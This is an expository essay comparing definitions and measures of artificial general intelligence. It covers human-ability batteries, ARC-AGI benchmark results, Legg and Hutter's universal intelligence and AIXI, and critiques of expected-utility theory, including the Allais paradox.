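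The same tests and the same human yardstick can give very different totals, depending on how one combines the scores. *A Definition of AGI* adds them up, so a high score in mathematics can make up for a low one in memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rejects this and averages the scores using a range of formulas that penalise imbalance to different degrees. This method lowers GPT-5's total from 57% to about 24%, according to *Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, an online summary of the proposal. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero, because one of its ten scores is zero.

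### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*). This definition doesn't depend on a theory of the mind, and a system could meet it without thinking like a human. Existing wages and prices can also be used to weight the tasks.

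*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a way to apply the idea, suggested by Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. An AI agent passes an "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer who doesn't know it is an AI decides to hire it. Mann would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, has arrived when agents can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

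Fletcher and Khan point out that definitions of this kind rarely specify which humans are the standard. Outperforming "humans" at accountancy could mean outperforming the best accountant, an average one, or a person picked at random, who probably cannot do accounts. They also discuss a reported agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI under which AGI would require $100 billion in profits. Hendrycks and colleagues object to any test based on profit, because the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent.

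The charter's definition is less crude than a profit target, but it refers to humans twice, as the workers to outperform and as the customers whose spending determines what counts as valuable. This makes the target unstable. If machines made translation almost free, people would spend less on it, so it would become a smaller share of economically valuable work, and the machines' ability to translate would count for less. The definition also doesn't cover a capable system in a world without human buyers, whereas a utility function can be defined over any outcomes.

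### Chollet's case for human priors

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues for a human yardstick. He objects to measuring intelligence by skill at particular tasks, because developers can use enough training data or task-specific programming to make a system as good as they like at a chosen task without making it better at anything else. Deep Blue's skill at chess is an example. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

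Efficiency is a ratio, so a tester has to know a learner's prior knowledge and experience as well as the skill it reaches. Suppose two programs play an unfamiliar game equally well after ten attempts. If one of them came with a library of strategies for similar games, the other has learned more from the same experience. A test of skill acquisition must therefore specify what prior knowledge it allows. It must allow some, because a learner with no assumptions has no reason to prefer one generalisation from its experience to another.

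Chollet chooses "core knowledge" as the shared starting point for comparing people and programs. This is the small stock of concepts that developmental psychologists think people are born with or acquire very early. It includes the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes and that some things act towards goals, along with concepts for counting and comparing shapes. Nobody can remove an adult's grasp of objects, but a developer can add such knowledge to a program, so a comparison is fair only if both may use it. Chollet accepts that the result is anthropocentric. He thinks general intelligence means little until someone specifies its scope, and that the human scope is the one we know how to test.

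Chollet uses human beings as a baseline in this argument, so he does not need to claim that their concepts are the best ones. A biologist could in principle design a similar test around what octopuses know at birth, and it would measure something equally real.

### What happened to the ARC tests

Chollet built a test on these principles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the ARC competition, states that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version. Each task in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two members of the public.

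The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of small interactive games. The player receives no rules and no statement of the goal, and has to work out both by acting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the machine needs *a*, the machine scores

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

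so a machine that uses twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that uses half as many gets no bonus. Thinking between actions costs nothing. The number of actions stands for the amount of experience a player needed, which is what Chollet's definition says to count.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that by early December the later GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, and that Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard setup with 81.2%. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning competition score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

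In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, while the adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The standard setup is fairer between companies because every model gets the same interface, but the adapted one is arguably closer to the human test because people do not forget their reasoning after each move. Using human performance as the yardstick doesn't determine which setup gives the right comparison.

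It is also unclear what "human" means in the score. The Decoder gives the baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players, while ARC Prize described it in September as the median number of actions among players who finished a level, which excludes those who gave up. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. If that estimate is right, several models now beat the average tester on the standard setup too, though none has reached 100% there.

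On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games. This result is strong evidence that a machine can learn an unfamiliar game from less experience than a person needs, at least when the game is small and has fixed rules. It is weaker evidence about learning in general, because developers of recent models knew the format in advance. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game that combined its rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 scored below its predecessor. A requirement to fix prior knowledge is hard to enforce, because nobody outside a company can check what its model has trained on.

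### Strange intelligence

The events of September 2026 also showed how little people agree about when a machine has reached the human level. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that OpenAI declared the AGI era because of the 99.9% score. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definition. Forrester judged by its own criteria that AGI had arrived but was "barely competent". ARC Prize, whose test had prompted the discussion, did not call the model AGI. It had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that solving the test would not prove that a system was AGI, and it now plans a fourth version about inventing new ideas.

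Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think that using humans as the yardstick is a mistake. They reject the "linear model", which places every mind on one scale running from narrow AI through human-level AGI to superintelligence. The "human-level" standard shifts, they argue, because people revise it whenever machines reach it, as happened with chess. It is vague because nobody knows how to weigh one set of strengths and weaknesses against another. It is also arguably unprincipled because it favours whatever our species does well, though apes presumably have general intelligence too and could equally be the standard. People learn languages easily and reason badly about abstract propositions, so a standard based on people will tend to give too much weight to language learning and too little to abstract reasoning.

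Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman abilities next to surprising failures. An image-recognition program may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics infer from such errors that the program never understood the pictures, though nobody concludes from optical illusions that people lack general intelligence. Inferring broad ability from a high test score is no better. A high IQ score may go with a wider set of abilities in people, but that correlation holds in one species, and a machine can do well on the test without having the other abilities. The same doubt applies to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, whose groups of abilities come from correlations among human test-takers. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, a profile that would be extraordinary in a person.

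In the language of the axioms, Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that "at least as intelligent as" is complete. Some pairs of minds have no ranking, just as an agent's preferences may leave two options unranked. Many other pairs can still be ranked. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on each of the ten abilities and higher on seven, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. Neither a dolphin nor a chess program matches or exceeds the other on every ability, so any number that ranked them would reflect the weights someone had chosen.

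Supporters of a human yardstick can accept most of this. Hendrycks and colleagues already recommend publishing the whole profile, and an employer deciding whether a machine can replace a clerk has good reason to care about clerical abilities in particular. But supporters can no longer say that the total measures general intelligence, because it measures how much of the range of human abilities a machine covers, under one choice of weights.

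### Is "human level" a criterion?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, objects on formal grounds that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot define anything. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks, way of combining results or limit on resources. He argues that even with a representative person as the baseline, human ability is not general in any formal sense, because people are adapted to a narrow range of tasks and fail at others that are trivial for machines.

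In his alternative, nobody may call a system general without stating the tasks, how likely each one is, how to score performance and what resources the system may use. The generality of an agent *A* with a budget *B* is then

$$G_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B)\right]$$

where μ is a probability distribution over tasks, Π is the agent's performance on the task τ, and the expectation is the average over tasks drawn from μ. Majumdar's usual choice for Π is itself an expected utility. The utility here belongs to the task and records how well the agent did, so the agent need not have preferences that satisfy any axioms.

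The choice of task distribution can decide which agent scores higher. Suppose a program scores 0.9 on arithmetic and 0.3 on conversation, and a person scores 0.2 and 0.9. If half the tasks are arithmetic, the program averages 0.6 and the person 0.55. If 40% are arithmetic, the program averages 0.54 and the person 0.62. Majumdar also proves that, where a definition sets a pass mark, an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make an agent stop qualifying.

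Majumdar's first objection applies more to slogans than to careful tests. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public, gave them particular games and counted their actions, which supplies most of what Majumdar asks for. "Human-level on ARC-AGI-3" is therefore a meaningful claim, though "human-level" alone is not. The second objection is weaker, since Chollet never assumed that human abilities extend to every possible task. Majumdar does show that an explicit list of tasks and weights can replace the human being in the definition. But someone must still choose the list, and will usually choose tasks that matter to humans.

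### Measurability and scope

All these tests fix the tasks, so a tester doesn't have to discover what a system wants, a problem that expected-utility maximisation leaves open. The test supplies the goal or, in ARC-AGI-3, builds it into the game for the player to find. The tester can then compare systems and be proved wrong, as ARC Prize was about efficiency. The axioms of expected-utility maximisation provide no comparable score, because they describe how an agent's preferences fit together and don't measure how much it can achieve.

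Using people as the yardstick limits what these definitions can measure. A battery of human abilities gives no credit for a bat's sonar. The AGI score reaches its maximum of 100% at the level of a proficient adult, and an ARC level score reaches its maximum of 1 for anyone who matches the human baseline, so neither distinguishes a system slightly better than people from one that is far better. Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed their definitions largely to discuss systems that are far better than people.

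The defenders are right that the maximiser is less anthropocentric than these rivals. It is no less anthropomorphic, however, since none of these definitions requires a machine to have feelings or motives. The comparison also excludes definitions that measure achievement without mentioning people, such as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any definition of that kind can succeed. They argue that trying to list and weigh all possible tasks without human bias is either hopeless or will produce many equally plausible and equally arbitrary measures.

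## Scoring agents over all computable environments

One way to keep a capability-based definition from being human-centred is to avoid choosing particular tasks. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed scoring an agent on every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, and called this measure "in no way anthropocentric". They started from experts' definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then gave each part of that statement a mathematical form.

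### The formula

In this framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good learner will notice and may change its guess.

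Rewards let a tester set a goal for an agent that has no language, as a trainer does with a dog. The environment determines what earns a reward, so the goal can be anything from winning at chess to solving a puzzle. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, V is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment μ, and 2 to the power of −K(μ) is the weight of that environment. An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward, so it may involve chance.

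K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop, while a typical random string of the same length has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string will print it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10.

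The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter need a reference machine. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing one is much like choosing a programming language.

The measure ranks some simple agents as one would expect. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A basic program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation scores higher, since it can learn a little in almost any environment. The measure does not guarantee people a high score. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well people would do, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) mentions a related test in which people did no better than Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm.

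### AIXI and expected utility

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, and gives each one a starting probability equal to its weight in the formula. It revises these probabilities after every observation, considers every possible future, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because it tries something new whenever the information is likely to lead to enough reward later. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

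AIXI is literally an expected-utility maximiser, with rewards as its utilities and the weights as its initial probabilities. The measure has the same structure. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write an agent's score as its expected reward in a single weighted mixture of all the environments. The score is therefore the expected utility of placing that agent in an unknown environment, using the tester's probabilities and utilities.

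Expected-utility theory lets each agent have its own probabilities and utilities, provided its preferences are consistent. Universal intelligence uses the same probabilities and utilities to score every agent, and it gives a score to any rule for choosing actions, whether or not the rule satisfies the expected-utility axioms.

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid leaving choices to the tester. They considered a discount rate, which would make later rewards count for less, but rejected it because they wanted "a single definition of machine intelligence, not a range of definitions". Instead, they required the total reward in every environment to be limited. But a tester can still vary the reference machine, and the formula gives a different measure for each one.

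### How a ranking flips

Suppose agents P and Q do equally well everywhere except in two environments, A and B. P scores 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B, while Q scores 0.4 in A and 0.8 in B. On one reference machine, the shortest program for A is one bit long and the shortest for B is three bits, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. These environments contribute 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.475 to P's score and 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.3 to Q's, so P is more intelligent. On another machine, the lengths are swapped. P now gets 0.2125 and Q 0.45, so Q is more intelligent, although neither agent has changed. If the two programs were equally long, Q would be slightly ahead.

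Legg and Hutter knew about the problem and pointed out that the choice of machine has only a limited effect on complexity. One universal machine can run another's programs through a translator, so switching machines lengthens any program by at most the length of the translator. This limit is useful for long programs, where a few extra bits are a small fraction of the total. But even a 20-bit translator allows an environment's weight to change by a factor of about a million, and the environments with short programs contribute most to the score. In the example, a change of two bits was enough to cause the problem.

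### Why some weighting is necessary

Weighting all environments equally to avoid the choice is impossible if there are infinitely many, and it can make the measure useless if there are finitely many. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems. Results of this kind are known as no-free-lunch theorems.

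Suppose an agent has seen the sequence 1, 1, 1 and must predict whether the next digit is 0 or 1. If the worlds in which the sequence continues with 1 have the same total weight as those in which it continues with 0, either prediction is right half the time. The same is true of every later digit, so an agent that learns from the sequence does no better than random guessing. Experience helps only if the weights make some continuations more likely than others.

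Some critics concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because they do not weight environments equally. They are right, but this makes the choice of weights more important, since unequal weights are what allow a good learner to score higher. *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2011) proves a no-free-lunch result for a finite version of their measure and shows that the original is biased unless the choice of universal machine is restricted.

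We could also avoid weights by ranking one agent above another only if it does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, as GPT-5 does against GPT-4 on the ten human abilities. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent outranks another in this way over all computable environments. For any agent, one can construct environments that reward exactly what it does and punish whatever a rival does differently, so if two agents' results differ, each beats the other somewhere. Comparing agents over all computable environments therefore requires weights.

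Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that the weights should favour simplicity, because an algorithm with this bias can succeed in all problem domains that have some structure. This is a good reason to give more weight to worlds with regularities than to worlds without them, since no agent, human or not, can learn from pure noise. But the argument doesn't settle which of two regular worlds is simpler, and P and Q may differ only in regular worlds.

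Legg and Hutter's own defence of simplicity relies partly on human judgement. They ask what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, although the polynomial

$$2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$$

also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter take the fact that intelligence tests mark 10 as correct to show that people consider preferring the simplest explanation intelligent. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity.

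### Bad universal priors

Leike and Hutter investigated how much damage a badly chosen reference machine could do. Their main construction starts with any computable policy, such as doing nothing. The environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy, but once the agent departs from it, the agent enters "hell" and never receives reward again. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so AIXI begins almost certain that departing from the policy will end all reward.

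AIXI cannot discover its mistake by obeying, because the environment looks normal to an obedient agent. Suppose the machine gives the threat a probability of about 99%. Disobeying then has an expected reward of at most about 0.0099, so AIXI obeys whenever it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from obeying. If the policy is to predict every third digit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI follows it and scores worse than an agent that guesses at random.

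Leike and Hutter call these starting probabilities a dogmatic prior, and derive three results about the intelligence measure from constructions of this kind:

- An AIXI built on one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses another.
- For any given AIXI, there is a measure on which it scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1.
- Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the highest score on some measure.

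They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. This is a striking verdict from Hutter, who helped propose the measure and in 2007, with Legg, listed objectivity among its virtues. Once the reference machine is fixed, the score is as objective as any other mathematical quantity, even if nobody can calculate it. But AIXI is certain to score highest only if the test uses AIXI's own reference machine.

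The choice of machine does much less harm when an agent only has to predict. A predictor finds out what came next whether it guessed right or wrong, so bad starting probabilities cause only a limited number of errors. An agent that acts sees only the results of its own actions, and may never try the action that would correct its beliefs. The usual practice in the mathematics of program length is to prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine (*Realism about the external world*, 2026). Leike and Hutter's results mean that universal intelligence rankings do not meet this standard.

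*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that more exploration can help the agent. Leike and Hutter describe one agent that explores enough to approach the best available reward, on average over time, whichever reference machine is used. But it must take actions that it believes are very likely to lose reward or be dangerous, and it may fall into traps from which it can no longer reach a good result. Exploration also does not fix the measure, which still needs weights to combine an agent's results.

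### Can a simple machine solve the problem?

A defender could reject such strange machines and allow only simple ones, as Legg and Hutter suggested. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. But this restriction requires a measure of simplicity, and if we use the length of a translator, we must first choose the machine on which the translator runs. Requiring a short translator also would not exclude all dogmatic machines. By Leike and Hutter's calculation, the dogmatic machine in the 99% example needs at most seven extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. Running its programs on the ordinary machine takes a longer translator, because the translator has to describe the policy, but "do nothing" can be described briefly.

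The mathematician Markus Müller tried to find natural machines without starting from a chosen one. He imagined moving at random between universal machines, with moves more likely when the program translating between two machines is short, and weighting each machine by how often it would come up in the long run. He found that no stable long-run frequencies exist. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers only a partial answer, a condition that any suitable class of machines would have to meet. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes another approach, by Hutter and Peter Sunehag, which looks for machines on which programs with high utility are short. The weights then depend on a utility function, so someone has to decide whose utility function to use.

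Legg and Veness tested the measure by generating thousands of random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to serve as environments. They ran several learning programs in these environments, and in trials of 100,000 steps the agents finished in the expected order, from one that acted at random up to an approximation of AIXI. Small changes to the machine, such as using more symbols or swapping the positions of the reward and the observation, made no important difference.

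This is encouraging but weak evidence for Legg and Hutter's reply. Legg and Veness acknowledge that one machine gives only one data point. They also expect a machine resembling the programming language Lisp to favour environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog to favour logical rules. Several of their agents were also improved versions of others, so the agents' ranking was likely to survive a change of weights. Agents with different strengths, like P and Q, would be a harder test.

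Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, provides something closer to one, although agents in his test continue sequences and do not act on an environment. He uses language models as the reference machines. One sequence begins Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, and the rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". A program for this on a minimal computer would have to contain the geography, but a language model already contains it, so a few words are enough to specify the rule. The difficulty of a question depends on how many bits it takes to specify a hint that leads the model to the answer, and on how long the model then takes to reach it.

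The test covered twelve models. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, Claude Haiku 4.5 could handle harder questions than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: Haiku's estimated success rate fell to two-thirds at a difficulty of 69 bits, and Flash-Lite's at 59. With a version of Phi-4 as the reference machine, the order reversed, with Haiku at 59 bits and Flash-Lite at 71. Near the top, GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Opus 5 by 10 bits with Qwen and trailed it by 3 with Phi-4. The broad division between strong and weak models was the same with both reference machines. The sets of approved questions also differed between the two machines, with 51 questions in one and 38 in the other, so chance may explain some of the reversals. Even so, these results don't support the idea that the choice of reference machine hardly matters for capable agents.

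Hernández-Orallo openly chooses to fix the representations "to human culture", much as Chollet wants tests to start from concepts that people share, and he admits that his questions favour English and Western culture. Fixing them this way gives him a measure of difficulty that works well. Across all twelve models, the questions rated harder were usually the ones the models got wrong. Anyone who objects to this choice of culture can use a different language model.

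Legg and Hutter have also become more cautious. *From AGI to ASI*, which they wrote with Genewein and others, says that its use of their score is "not literal" and that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice. It suggests that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. Its working definitions of AGI and superintelligence compare machines with people. The paper does not withdraw the theory, but it refers to human beings when applying it.

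### Intelligence without a fixed objective

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, objected in 2025 that universal intelligence gives credit only for reward, so an agent that skilfully pursues something else gets a low score. She compares this to calling a machine that fills the world with paperclips stupid because it makes few staples.

Taylor proposes that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which help with almost any final goal. A paperclip maker and a staple maker would both benefit from harnessing the energy of stars, so we could compare them by how well they do that. Taylor thus measures agents' capability using the kind of goals that Omohundro and Bostrom used to predict what capable agents would do.

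The proposal lets a tester score an agent without knowing what it ultimately wants. It works less well for single-step tasks, such as answering a mathematics question, where there may be no resources to gather. When a reader raised this, Taylor replied that tasks with many steps are more relevant to intelligent agency. The definition also gives a low score to an agent whose only goal is to die as soon as possible, however cleverly it pursues that goal. Taylor presents the definition as rough and accepts that it may depend on von Neumann and Morgenstern's idea of an agent.

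The proposal also needs weights, because a tester must decide how much energy is worth compared with, say, knowledge or computing power. Whether something is useful for "almost any" goal depends on how one counts goals, and Taylor notes elsewhere in the same essay that a seemingly neutral probability distribution over goals depends on how one describes them. The proposal therefore removes the fixed reward, but the tester must still choose which goals count and how much.

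### Where the human element went

Legg and Hutter removed human beings from most of the definition. An agent's score does not depend on whether it resembles a person, and nobody selects the environments for their importance to people. That makes universal intelligence much less anthropocentric than a battery of human abilities. But the mathematics does not settle the weights, which depend on the choice of reference machine. A tester can choose a machine because it resembles the real world, encodes human knowledge or makes useful programs short, and each of these reasons brings in human interests or experience. A machine chosen without such reasons need not be human-centred, but then nobody has a reason to prefer its ranking of agents to the opposite one.

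Expected-utility maximisation does not require this choice, but only because it does not produce a score by itself. To score an agent with it, a tester must supply the probabilities and utilities, and so far all the testers have been human.

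## The charge that the maximiser is an idealised human

Many critics charge that the agent in expected-utility theory is economists' idealised version of a person. This goes further than the complaint that people choose the numbers used to score a machine. The charge combines four claims, about the theory's origin, the psychology it assumes, the motives it leads people to expect of machines, and its use as a definition of intelligence. A critic can be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

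### A theory made for gamblers

Expected utility began with a bet called the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays the player $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible length of game adds $1 to the average payoff (a half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), so the average is infinite, yet nobody would pay much to play. Daniel Bernoulli explained this in 1738 by proposing that people care about the utility of money, which grows more slowly than the amount. If utility is the logarithm of the payoff, the game is worth the same as $4 for certain.

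Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, traces the theory from this puzzle through von Neumann and Morgenstern into economics, and then into AI. The computer scientists Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, write that AI researchers are trying to build a synthetic *Homo economicus*, and call it *machina economicus*. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, also finds the "Mythical Agent" of neoclassical economics at the basis of modern AI.

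These economists and computer scientists don't mean this as an accusation. Parkes told Harvard's engineering school that AI and economics share a language of utility, probability and reasoning about others. Naudé thinks AI systems may resemble *Homo economicus* more than people do, partly because developers screen out human quirks by choosing non-human agents. But if engineers build machines to match the theory, the match is poor evidence that the theory suits non-human agents in general.

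Defenders answer that a theory's origin does not fix its content, and that this theory describes real people badly. Their standard example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Imagine a draw with 100 tickets and four ways of assigning the prizes:

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
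| C | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain. Offered C or D, the same people often prefer D, because an 11% chance of winning feels much like a 10% chance and the prize is five times as large. No utility function fits both preferences. Writing U(1), U(5) and U(0) for the utilities of $1 million, $5 million and nothing, a maximiser prefers A to B only if

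$$U(1) > 0.89\,U(1) + 0.10\,U(5) + 0.01\,U(0)$$

which simplifies to 0.11 U(1) > 0.10 U(5) + 0.01 U(0). Preferring D to C requires

$$0.10\,U(5) + 0.90\,U(0) > 0.11\,U(1) + 0.89\,U(0)$$

which simplifies to the same inequality the other way round. Caution about money can't explain the pattern, since the contradiction holds whatever the three utilities are. The pattern breaks the independence axiom, which requires an agent to ignore tickets 1–89 in both choices because they pay the same whichever option it takes. (Naudé's summary of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves this axiom out, but the theorem fails without it.)

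Allais put such questions, with prizes in francs, to participants at a conference in Paris in 1952. According to Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022), most of them chose A and D, as did about 65% of the colleagues and students he asked later. Savage also chose A and D, a combination that violates his own postulates. In The Big Questions' version of the story, *The Noble Savage* (2010), Allais interrupted one of Savage's talks to ask the questions.

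How often people choose this way depends on how experimenters set up the choice. Conversable Economist reports that three economists who reviewed 81 experiments called the paradox "fragile". It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one. It tends to reverse when the risky lotteries divide their probability equally between the best and worst outcomes.

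Economists are also arguing about a related pattern, the common ratio effect. In the example Yudkowsky uses in *The Allais Paradox*, people prefer $24,000 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $27,000, but prefer a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning multiplied by 0.34, so a maximiser who takes the safer option in one pair takes it in both. But noise could also produce the effect. Multiplying the chances by 0.34 shrinks the difference in expected utility to about a third, so people whose choices are partly random will pick their less preferred option more often in the second pair. *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) therefore had 900 participants put values on the options, and found no systematic preference of this kind.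 *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) replies that valuation tests are themselves biased, and defends the older method of asking people to choose.

Defenders can say that people don't choose as a maximiser would without settling whether people have inconsistent preferences or just choose erratically. But the critics' charge is that the maximiser is an idealised human, and an ideal can be human even if nobody lives up to it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) found some support for this view. They asked people which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, had them choose among lotteries, and let them reconsider any choices that conflicted with those axioms. Many wanted to follow the axioms and changed their choices to do so.

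A later experiment, *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), suggests that the ideal is less widely shared. It modified Nielsen and Rehbeck's method to reduce bias, and the share of participants who endorsed an axiom ranged from about 40% to over 80%, depending on the axiom. About a quarter of participants broke an axiom in a way that the researchers could interpret clearly, and nearly 70% of those violations were intentional. These results are consistent with Allais's view that the people who chose A and D were being reasonable and that the theory was wrong.

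Even if everyone endorsed the axioms, that would not make them specific to humans. People also endorse not contradicting themselves, which is not a specifically human standard. The critics need to find an assumption in the theory that comes from the gambler or the consumer and doesn't suit other agents. Economists do add such assumptions. Naudé describes product-recommendation software that became better at predicting choices when its developers gave it the kind of utility function economists use for shoppers, which allows for one product replacing or complementing another. That assumption is human-centred and useful for predicting human purchases, but none of the axioms requires it.

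Expected-utility theory resembles the gambling table more than the gambler. A roulette player knows every possible outcome before betting. Savage called such decision problems "small worlds", and Naudé argues that using expected utility restricts AI systems to them. If so, this is a serious limit on the theory, but it applies to people as well as machines, because neither could list everything that might happen when starting a business.

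### Belief, desire and a single self

We explain what people do by what they believe and what they want. For example, a walker takes an umbrella because she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. The formula for expected utility represents beliefs as probabilities and wants as utilities, so a critic can say that it is everyday psychology in symbols. The formula also seems to assume a single self that persists and keeps its goals.

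Defenders reply that "belief" and "desire" here refer to roles that things very unlike people, such as the stock market and the chess engine Stockfish, can fill. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares explain how a market fills the role of belief. Anyone who sees that a share price is too low can profit by buying, which pushes the price up. The price therefore responds to evidence as a belief should, even if no trader holds the overall estimate.

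A market can combine its traders' information without combining their wants. Its prices may be accurate even though the traders all want different things, and wants are harder to combine than information. Suppose three programs merge and decide by majority vote. The first ranks three outcomes X, Y, Z in that order, the second ranks them Y, Z, X, and the third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Each program's preferences are transitive, but the merged system's aren't, so no utility function can represent them. If the programs had instead added up their utilities using agreed weights, the merged system would have had a utility function.

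Copying raises a different problem, because it becomes unclear what to count as one agent. Bostrom expects that advanced software could swap memories, download skills and rewrite its own personality, so that a population of such agents would be more like a "functional soup" than a society of persons. He suggests that we might then identify agents by their final values, following a goal through whichever programs are pursuing it at the time. This way of identifying agents leaves out the body, personality and memories of a human self and keeps only its goals.

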